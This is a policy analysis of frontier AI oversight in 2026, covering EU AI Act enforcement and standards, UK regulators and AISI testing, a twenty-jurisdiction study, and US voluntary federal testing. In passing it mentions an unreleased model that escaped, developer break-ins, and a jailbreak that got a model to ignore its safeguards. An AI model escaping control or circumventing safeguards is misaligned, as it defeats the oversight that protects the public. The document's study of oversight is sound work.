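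In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. All enforcement steps known up to early December 2026 are requests of this kind. The Commission has not announced a fine or a recall.

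Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents, and its text supports arguments on both sides. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and one of OpenAI's models was still unreleased when it escaped. However, Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development. A narrow reading would largely exclude internal deployment before launch, when some of the worst known incidents happened.

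Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post". He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. His complaint points to a wider weakness in the system, which depends on developers to test their own models and report what goes wrong.

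The Act gives the Office several ways to check on developers. It can demand documents and run its own tests. Since the summer it has also had a secure channel for whistleblowers, and one for firms that build on a model to complain about its developer. These are advantages over a voluntary scheme, but the Office needs enough staff to use them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. That is little more than one person for each developer that received the August request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

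EU lawmakers accepted part of the criticism. The omnibus now requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but it gives no figure and leaves funding to the ordinary budget procedure.

### The Scientific Panel

A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts began work in June 2026. It advises the Office on which models carry systemic risk and helps develop methods for testing them. It can also seek information from developers through the Commission and support national authorities in cross-border cases.

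The panel's most important power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a systemic risk. An alert can prompt the Office to evaluate the model, and the Commission may appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. The panel adds expertise that a 36-person unit may lack, and lets outside scientists raise an alert without waiting for the developer. It cannot fine a developer or restrict a model, and the Commission decides how to respond to an alert.

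### High-risk uses and regulated products

The sector rules apply to finished applications, which the Act calls AI systems, whichever model they contain. Some systems are high-risk because of how they are used. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists uses in employment, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as toys and medical devices, that EU law already regulates and that need an outside check for health or safety reasons.

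The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, run a quality-management system and monitor the product after sale. For most of the listed uses, the company assesses its own compliance. The maker of a CV-sorting tool, for example, will itself declare that the tool complies. Only biometric systems currently require an outside assessor, so the sector part of the Act will bring less independent evaluation than one might expect.

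Regulated products keep their existing system of checks. A medical device often needs approval from a notified body, a certifier that a national authority has designated. The notified body will examine the AI requirements as part of the device's ordinary assessment, so the manufacturer does not need a separate one. Manufacturers that product law allows to assess themselves may still do so, but only if they apply standards that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until such standards are finished, manufacturers may be unable to use this cheaper option.

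Most of the Act does not apply directly to aviation. Instead, the Commission writes AI requirements into aviation law, and the aviation authorities enforce them through their own procedures. The omnibus moved machinery to the same arrangement, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028. Supporters of this approach want to avoid duplicate rules, but it makes the protection depend on how faithfully the Commission carries the requirements over.

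### Who enforces the sector rules

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, the regulators that inspect products on sale and can remove unsafe ones. The national financial supervisor generally oversees a bank's credit-scoring system. The AI Office is responsible instead when the same corporate group makes both the model and the application, as with a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, or when the application is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still keep control of integrated systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, finance and the courts. A national authority that suspects a breach by a system under the AI Office can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

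Member states have been slow to prepare. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing reported by Yicai.

The two sets of rules also leave a gap where they meet. When a firm builds a high-risk tool on another company's model, the two companies must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide. But when a firm adapts a finished AI system, such as a general chatbot, the system's maker does not have to cooperate if it has clearly ruled out changing the system into a high-risk one. The firm would then have to show that its tool is safe while knowing little about how the underlying system works.

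### The burden on firms

Businesses have complained about the cost of these rules, and lawmakers partly agreed. The European Parliament and Council say that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". Besides the new dates, the omnibus simplifies paperwork for smaller companies and narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI feature that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger someone. The Commission may also waive particular requirements for products whose own safety law already gives equal protection.

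For now, nobody has to meet the high-risk requirements, though lawmakers maintain that the changes do not lower the level of protection, and in the long run that may prove true. Some products will be exempt for longer. A company that lawfully puts a system on the market before the new date can keep selling that type of system afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that plans to sell an unchanged hiring tool for years therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027. The exemption is probably less useful for tools built on frontier models, because replacing the model may count as a significant change.

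### How harmonised standards work

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but doesn't define how accurate or robust they must be. The Commission asks European standards bodies to work out such details, and for AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies. Committees of experts write a draft, the national bodies comment and vote on it, and the Commission decides whether to publish a reference to the final text in the Official Journal. If it does, the text becomes a harmonised standard.

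A company that follows such a standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means a regulator must assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless the regulator produces evidence to the contrary. The presumption applies only to those requirements, so following a standard on data quality does not protect a company in a dispute about cybersecurity. Companies may ignore the standard, but they must then demonstrate compliance another way.

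The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, well before the high-risk rules were due to apply. More than a year after that deadline, the omnibus cited the standards' delay as a main reason for postponing those rules. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* argues that the postponement is justified because companies need the standards to turn legal requirements into working procedures.

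That argument is reasonable, since otherwise each company would have to guess what a regulator will accept. However, a technical committee's delay has now delayed the law. The Commission originally proposed tying the new start date to the readiness of the standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for the listed uses. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which companies can plan around and nobody can postpone by holding up a draft standard, but the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

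### ISO and IEC

Two worldwide bodies also write AI standards, through a joint committee called SC 42. ISO covers most industries, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and improve its procedures. SC 42 has also published standards on vocabulary, risk management and the competence of firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, but neither these nor ISO/IEC 42001 provides a test for whether a frontier model can help someone grow a dangerous virus.

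Under the Vienna Agreement, CEN and ISO cooperate on drafts, and Europe can adopt an international text as its own, which saves companies from following two versions of the same method. However, an ISO standard gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act unless the EU has made it a harmonised standard. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to other people's health, safety and rights. The European committee therefore drafted a separate quality-management standard, which went out for public comment in October 2025.

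### The missing standard for testing models

In 2023 the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models, even though Article 55 requires developers of those models to follow "standardised protocols" when evaluating them. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a 2024 working paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues pointed out that no standards for these evaluations existed. They proposed an EU taskforce of independent researchers to write them and keep them current.

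The paper sets out four qualities of a good evaluation. The result should be true within the test, not a product of chance or the wording of a question (internal validity). The paper cites a science benchmark that fell short because its results varied noticeably across ten runs. The result should also hold outside the test (external validity). Meta checked whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but not how it would behave once somebody removed its safeguards, which is inexpensive to do with an open-weight model. Other people should be able to repeat the evaluation and get a consistent result (reproducibility), and to run it easily on their own equipment (portability).

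Paskov and colleagues warned that rigid standards could do harm in such a fast-changing field, so they wanted a standing taskforce that could revise them. They followed Manheim and colleagues, who had called for audit standards boards in an early version of their paper. Paskov and colleagues suggested housing the taskforce in the Scientific Panel or the Advisory Forum, both created by the Act. CEN has a permanent seat in the forum, so work there could have reached ISO through the Vienna Agreement.

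Part of the idea remains in the Scientific Panel's job of developing evaluation methods. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and his work includes model testing. Neither he nor the panel can give a testing protocol the legal standing of a harmonised standard. The Commission would have to request such a standard, and the standards bodies would have to write it more quickly than they have written the others.

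## Sector regulators beside a testing institute: the United Kingdom and twenty other jurisdictions

The United Kingdom has no counterpart to the AI Act. In a March 2023 white paper, the government instead asked existing regulators to apply five common principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, through the laws they already enforced. For example, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) covers AI in medical devices, and the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority cover it in finance. None of these regulators is in charge of frontier models, which AISI has tested since its creation in November 2023. AISI has no power over the companies that build them.

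The regulators who can issue orders mostly see finished products, while the scientists who examine the underlying model can only advise. This division matters most when a model changes after someone has bought a product that depends on it.

### A hospital's triage tool

Suppose a hospital in England buys software that reads patients' descriptions of symptoms and ranks the patients by urgency. A small company makes the tool and runs it on a frontier model rented from a developer in California. Then the developer updates the model, and the tool starts to rank chest pain in women as less urgent than before.

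The MHRA has the most power over the tool's maker. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing or monitoring disease, and a clinical triage tool will usually qualify. The maker must show that the device is safe and performs as claimed, keep technical documentation and register with the MHRA. The maker can itself declare the lowest-risk devices compliant, but riskier ones need a certificate from an approved body, a certifier designated by the MHRA. Since June 2025 the maker has also had to follow a plan for monitoring the device in use. It must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two if they seriously threaten public health. If the device proves unsafe, the authorities can order the maker to correct it or stop supplying it.

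The maker is responsible for the altered tool even though it did not make the change. It should test the tool again before nurses rely on it, and it will generally need to report a significant change to any approved body that certified the tool. But it can do this only if it knows about the update. A careful maker would have required advance notice in its contract, or tied its tool to a dated version of the model, which postpones the update until the developer retires that version.

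The MHRA can demand much less of the hospital, which only uses the device. It encourages staff to report faults through its Yellow Card scheme and can send out safety alerts. Most of the hospital's duties come from other sources. An NHS clinical-safety standard, DCB0160, requires it to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and reassess the risks when the software changes. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals in England, can act against those that provide unsafe care.

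The MHRA has the least power over the developer, even though the developer caused the fault. A general-purpose model is not a medical device unless its developer intends it for a medical purpose. If the developer advertised the model for ranking patients, it could take on a manufacturer's duties. Otherwise the MHRA must act through the tool maker, which is responsible for the components it buys. If the developer will not explain what it changed, the MHRA can take the triage tool off the market, but the model stays on sale to everyone else.

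### A bank with the same model

Financial regulators can reach further up the supply chain. Suppose a bank uses the same model to help assess loan applications. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects large banks to keep an inventory of their models, including those from outside suppliers, and to have independent staff validate them. The bank's contracts for important outsourced services should give the bank and its regulators the right to obtain information and carry out audits. After the update, a supervisor could ask who approved the new version and what tests the bank ran, and could hold a named senior manager responsible for the answer.

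The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 also allows the Treasury to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The financial regulators can then make rules for that supplier, investigate it and give it directions. If the Treasury designated a frontier developer, the regulators would oversee it directly, but only for its services to financial firms, so they would have no reason to check whether the same model could help someone grow a dangerous virus.

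### What sector rules can and cannot do

Both examples show why a government might start with sector rules. A medical regulator can compare what the triage tool did with what an experienced nurse would have done, and the MHRA can remove a dangerous device without waiting for Parliament to define a frontier model.

The main weakness is that no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself. Suppose the same update also leads the bank's software to misread some applicants' incomes, and an airline's maintenance assistant to skip entries in a log. Each regulator receives too few reports to justify an investigation, and nobody adds them together. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that none of the governments they studied had a mechanism for combining related incidents that individually fall below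 the reporting threshold.

Several regulators could also end up asking one developer the same questions, each with less technical knowledge than the developer has. It would be more sensible for AISI to examine the model once and share its findings with them all, but AISI needs access to the model to do that.

### AISI's access depends on goodwill

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI has more than 100 technical specialists (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in testing models before release. It adds that AISI has "no legal power to compel companies to share models" and that its access has been under threat.

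Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that ministers had spent the previous few weeks negotiating with AI companies and the US government to preserve AISI's access to the most powerful models before their release. The talks succeeded, and AISI was by then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But because this access depends on negotiation, partly with another country's government, it could end without anyone breaking a law.

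On the same day, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The institute wants to develop good practice with the companies, and this practice might later inform formal technical standards. The work follows a promise that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, made at the United Nations on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. That aim is softer than the one in the King's Speech of July 2024, when the Labour government said it would seek legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models.

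There are reasons not to make safety testing compulsory. AISI wrote to the Prime Minister at the end of November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A law requiring those methods might entrench tests that AISI itself considers inadequate. Developers may also speak more freely to scientists who cannot fine them. Most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, so Britain could find it hard to enforce an order against them.

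But voluntary cooperation is least dependable when AISI and a developer disagree. If a model failed a biological-risk test two weeks before launch, AISI could warn the developer and ministers, but the developer could still launch it. On 18 November, MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company safety assessments differ. They also identified ten gaps in British law. For example, the government has no statutory power to obtain a model or halt its deployment, and nobody has to report incidents or independently verify a company's safety claims.

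One gap concerns what developers do with models before release. It has become more pressing because AISI also reported in its letter to the Prime Minister that companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. Burnham read the passage to MPs on 30 November, according to a transcript that the committee's chair published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

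Burnham used the same hearing to propose four international "guardrails", one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline for now.

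The Dumfries House Principles, which developers signed a few days later, barely change the legal position. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that runs conferences on UK-US relations, drafted them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories. The ten principles include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping them under human control. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Breaking a public promise may embarrass a company, but some of the principles, such as "prudence" and "human dignity", are hard to test in a laboratory.

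### What is before Parliament

The UK government has not introduced a bill dedicated to frontier AI. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. A month earlier, members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*).

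The UK's closest thing to a frontier AI law is a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services such as health, energy and water. The bill would require these services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its stated purpose is to help the authorities understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

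Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the amendment goes much further than that and would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. An energy company's use of a model could be enough to make the model's developer a "critical supplier" under the bill. Smith objects that the government introduced such a broad power at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it.

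If Smith has read the clause correctly, it would use sector law to give Britain its first power to demand tests of a frontier model. The bill would cover a developer because a power company or hospital depends on its model, regardless of the model's size. A model that no essential service used could be just as dangerous and still fall outside the bill. The secondary legislation will show whether ministers want routine testing or only the power to investigate after an attack.

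Smith also warns that Britain could lose early access to new models if it regulates, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so the 7% probably reflects other rules or commercial decisions. The warning is still reasonable, because Britain depends on foreign models to defend its networks.

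The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). On 30 November the government was still promising to pass the bill and planned a further amendment on whether the new rules should cover its own services.

### Twenty governments without a frontier developer

Britain's position is common among countries that use frontier models but do not control the companies that make them. Schwab and colleagues call such places "AI middle powers". Their August 2026 working paper covers twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union as a whole.

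The researchers included only jurisdictions where no locally headquartered company had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2025 California law. They relied on published estimates of training computation as of 30 July 2026. France and Canada were borderline, but the models of their best-known developers, Mistral and Cohere, fell below the threshold. A jurisdiction also needed some influence over how people use AI, through its market size, regional standing or own rule-making. The researchers did not limit the group to rich countries, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

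Schwab and colleagues then read laws, guidance, national strategies and draft bills, and coded each provision separately. They looked for four things:

- duties to assess systemic risks
- arrangements for evaluating models and verifying claims about them
- prohibitions, with some means of detecting breaches
- reporting of serious incidents

When the researchers confirmed that a jurisdiction had nothing in one of these areas, they recorded the absence as a result. This is more informative than counting AI laws, since a long national strategy may not require anyone to do anything. Local experts helped check the findings.

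Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas. Eleven had provisions in all four, but only five had more than one in each. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, so most have little legal force. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Careful definitions appear mainly in guidance and strategies, where they matter least. These percentages give a vague sentence in a strategy the same weight as a duty backed by a heavy fine, so they describe the style of regulation better than its strength.

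The institutions follow the British pattern, in that four in five of the bodies the study identified as having a role in governing AI have mandates older than general-purpose AI. Incident reports therefore go through channels built for other purposes, and duties fall on those the older law already covered, usually the hospital, bank or platform that uses the AI. Prohibitions concern uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities. A regulator enforcing a ban on a use usually has to wait until somebody misuses the system.

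Almost none of the institutes that evaluate models in these jurisdictions can act on what they find. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations. Kenya, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States belong to a ten-member network that completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance may make the institutes' results easier to compare, but it gives them no new legal powers.

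Older industries also separate the laboratory that tests a product from the authority that can ban it, so evaluators' lack of enforcement powers is not necessarily a defect. The separation becomes a weakness when the laboratory has no such authority to report to. In Britain, the MHRA can act on a finding about a medical device, but no regulator has a clear duty to act on a finding that a general model can help someone make a biological weapon.

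Anton Leicht thinks that middle powers like these cannot do much to constrain foreign developers and should concentrate on how AI is used at home. Schwab and colleagues wrote partly to test his argument. These countries place almost no binding duties on developers, which fits Leicht's view but may only show that governments have not tried. Schwab and colleagues argue that a country can close many of its own gaps without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. For example, a national body could collect reports of small incidents from every sector without a developer's permission.

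### Watching the whole industry

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors checked the health of individual banks but missed the risks building up across all of them. They have since added macro-prudential rules, which cover the financial system as a whole. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), presented at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, proposes a similar system for frontier developers. It would begin with internal deployment, which existing rules often miss because product law mainly takes effect at release.

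Half of the plan concerns warnings. Company test teams, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, loss of control, security breaches or hidden flaws to a public coordinator, which in Britain would be AISI. The coordinator would rank the reports by severity, look for signs that several companies share the problem and alert the relevant working group (cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, loss of control, or theft and sabotage). Each group would have agreed in advance what to do, such as cutting a model off from a network. If someone found a way around one company's safeguards, other companies could respond before attackers tried it on them.

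The rest of the plan adjusts safeguards to risk, much as banking rules require more capital for riskier loans. Riskier models would face tighter network isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment or more audits. One measure of risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computation used in training, adjusted for efficiency. *A* is the model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous system so far, and *R* is its reach relative to the most widely deployed model. Both run from 0 to 1. If a company connects a model to many more of its systems, so that *R* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the score increases fivefold even though the model is the same. A test of the model alone would not detect that change.

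Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and gives more weight to independent testers and deeper access. With fully independent testers, Mehta's provisional weights work out as follows:

| Testers' access | Weight per hour | Hours needed to score 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the model's internals | 1.0 | 100 |
| Permission to retrain the model | 0.7 | 143 |
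| Programming interface with raised limits | 0.4 | 250 |
| Ordinary programming interface | 0.2 | 500 |

The weights give developers a reason to allow testers more access, since a company that grants full access needs a fifth of the testing time. The weights don't measure how well testers use those hours, although Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier work. A third score, for how consistently a model follows its safety rules under attack, would add some evidence about results.

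Because *A* is relative, the damage estimate could miss the kind of shared risk the system is meant to detect. If every company's best model became more autonomous at the same time, each would still score close to 1, and the total would rise only if computation or reach rose too. Mehta would also track results on dangerous-capability tests and the pace of improvement on standard tasks, which might reveal this shared increase in autonomy.

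The proposal would connect the testing of individual models with oversight of the AI industry, but it gives hospital and banking regulators no specific role, though they could help. The MHRA might be the first to notice that triage tools from different makers had failed in the same week. A coordinator could then ask whether the tools shared a model and warn the banks that used it. Mehta suggests extending the system to released products later. The system would start as a voluntary pilot and later become a legal requirement. Until then, AISI could receive a company's reports but not require them.

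## Voluntary federal testing in the United States

The US government has chosen a voluntary testing scheme, although it is better placed than Britain to make frontier developers submit to tests because many of the leading ones are American. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let federal agencies test their most capable models for hacking ability before release. Before the scheme was ready, his administration also forced two of Anthropic's models offline and pressed OpenAI to hold back one of its own.

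### What the order asks of developers

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to any "covered frontier model", meaning one whose "advanced cyber capabilities" exceed a level that federal agencies set in a classified process. It sets no threshold for training computation. Three bodies lead the work: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models qualify.

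Government testing of models' abilities helps with two problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised: small models that fall below a computation threshold, and developers who avoid looking for dangerous skills. But the agencies can measure only the models that developers bring to them. The order also covers only hacking, so a model would not qualify for being able to help someone grow a dangerous virus.

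A developer that takes part can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and help to choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from the date those partners receive the model, although news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. For example, if a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 31 October and to the public a month later, the government could start testing on 1 October.

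Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the order's terms. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the figure was 90 days in an earlier draft. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued the longer period would slow product releases. The order does not provide for further tests after release, or for any tests of models that companies use only internally.

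Most of the remaining text is about defending computer systems. Agencies must help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry find and fix software flaws. These measures involve many of the same industries as sector rules, but they place no duties on a hospital or bank that uses AI.

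The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what agencies can do under that section. Another clause preserves the powers they already hold under other laws, so the order does not rule out blocking a model. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers against Anthropic.

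### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to write the tests and the terms for companies taking part. On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. The next day officials went through the framework with staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

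The order requires secrecy only for the tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. The administration could therefore publish the procedure, including how it protects a company's secrets and chooses trusted partners, without revealing any test questions.

The tests measure whether a model can find software vulnerabilities and break into outside networks, according to an official cited in The Yeshiva World's *White House Plans Voluntary Security Testing Of Advanced AI Models*. In Reuters' *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Rozen (2026) reported that the official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. Nobody outside the process can say how many models the agencies have tested or whether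 any has exceeded the threshold.

Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued federal agencies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right also called for publication, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and the White House is not known to have released it since.

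### CAISI's role and its new name

CAISI was testing models before the order. It began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. It had early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the early agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. This access allowed repeated testing, but the agreements did not require anyone to publish the results.

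NIST sets out the centre's current mandate on a page titled with CAISI's new official name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In September, Trump ordered federal departments and agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). "Superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical system that exceeds the best human minds, but NIST now applies the word to ordinary commercial models. The new name has changed the centre's work very little. Much of the mandate repeats a 2025 statement by the U.S. Department of Commerce almost word for word.

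CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its remit is wider than that of the classified tests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's evaluations. But the order puts the NSA's director in charge of designating models and gives NIST only a consulting role in designing the process.

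CAISI also helps industry develop voluntary standards and represents the United States abroad. It is instructed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to work for US dominance of international standards. Britain's AISI has sought shared standards with other countries. CAISI can cooperate on test methods, but its mandate gives it a reason to oppose an international body that would impose binding rules on American developers.

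In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal. The pause was either short or incomplete, because NIST has since published work on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models that the Chinese company Z.ai released after the order.

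CAISI has also continued to publish guidance. One draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers tests of "uplift", which is how much a model improves a person's performance at a task. Another document covers preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, which became urgent after the July break-ins. Both could help outside evaluators even if the NSA's tests stay secret.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

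On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. US export law can treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, and the order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from everyone else, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

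The government was worried about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was "narrow" and "non-universal", and that the ability it exposed was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The government has not published the evidence needed to settle this. If Anthropic was right, the restriction penalized one company for a weakness that its competitors' models also had.

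The department lifted the controls in late June, less than three weeks after imposing them. By then Anthropic had added cybersecurity safeguards (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). The intervention changed a frontier model quickly, which no fine under the EU's AI Act has yet done. But export controls are poorly suited to the problem, because an American hacker could have used the same jailbreak, and a company with a reliable way to verify nationality might have kept selling to US citizens without fixing anything.

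### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case involved no publicly known legal order. Under pressure from the administration to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, the company at first offered the models only to selected partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then talked for some weeks with senior officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what it described as a green light from the government.

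Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not specify them, so it is impossible to tell whether the government's tests made the models safer. The episode also shows that a ban on mandatory preclearance may have little effect in practice. OpenAI had no known legal duty to wait for approval, but it had good reason to wait, and did, having just seen Anthropic lose access to its own customers.

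Some lawyers had expected the voluntary scheme to harden in this way. Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted that it creates substantial machinery, including a government-managed review period. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

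### The case for voluntary testing

The clearest advantage of voluntary testing is speed. The agencies wrote their framework in 60 days, far faster than European standards bodies have worked. The agencies can also revise a test without waiting for Congress, which is useful when models' hacking ability improves within months.

Cooperation may also produce better evidence. The Congressional Research Service thinks early access could help agencies detect vulnerabilities and possible misuse sooner, and that participating companies may gain closer help with security. NSA staff presumably know attack methods that they could never include in a public test. Developers may also tell NSA staff more, as they may with AISI, because neither can fine them. However, holding detailed information about many companies' models would make federal systems a more attractive target.

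The administration bases its own argument on innovation. In the order's opening section, it rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and credits the industry's success to the removal of earlier rules. A short, predictable review burdens a developer much less than an open-ended one. Altman supported government testing provided it was "understandable, fair and quick".

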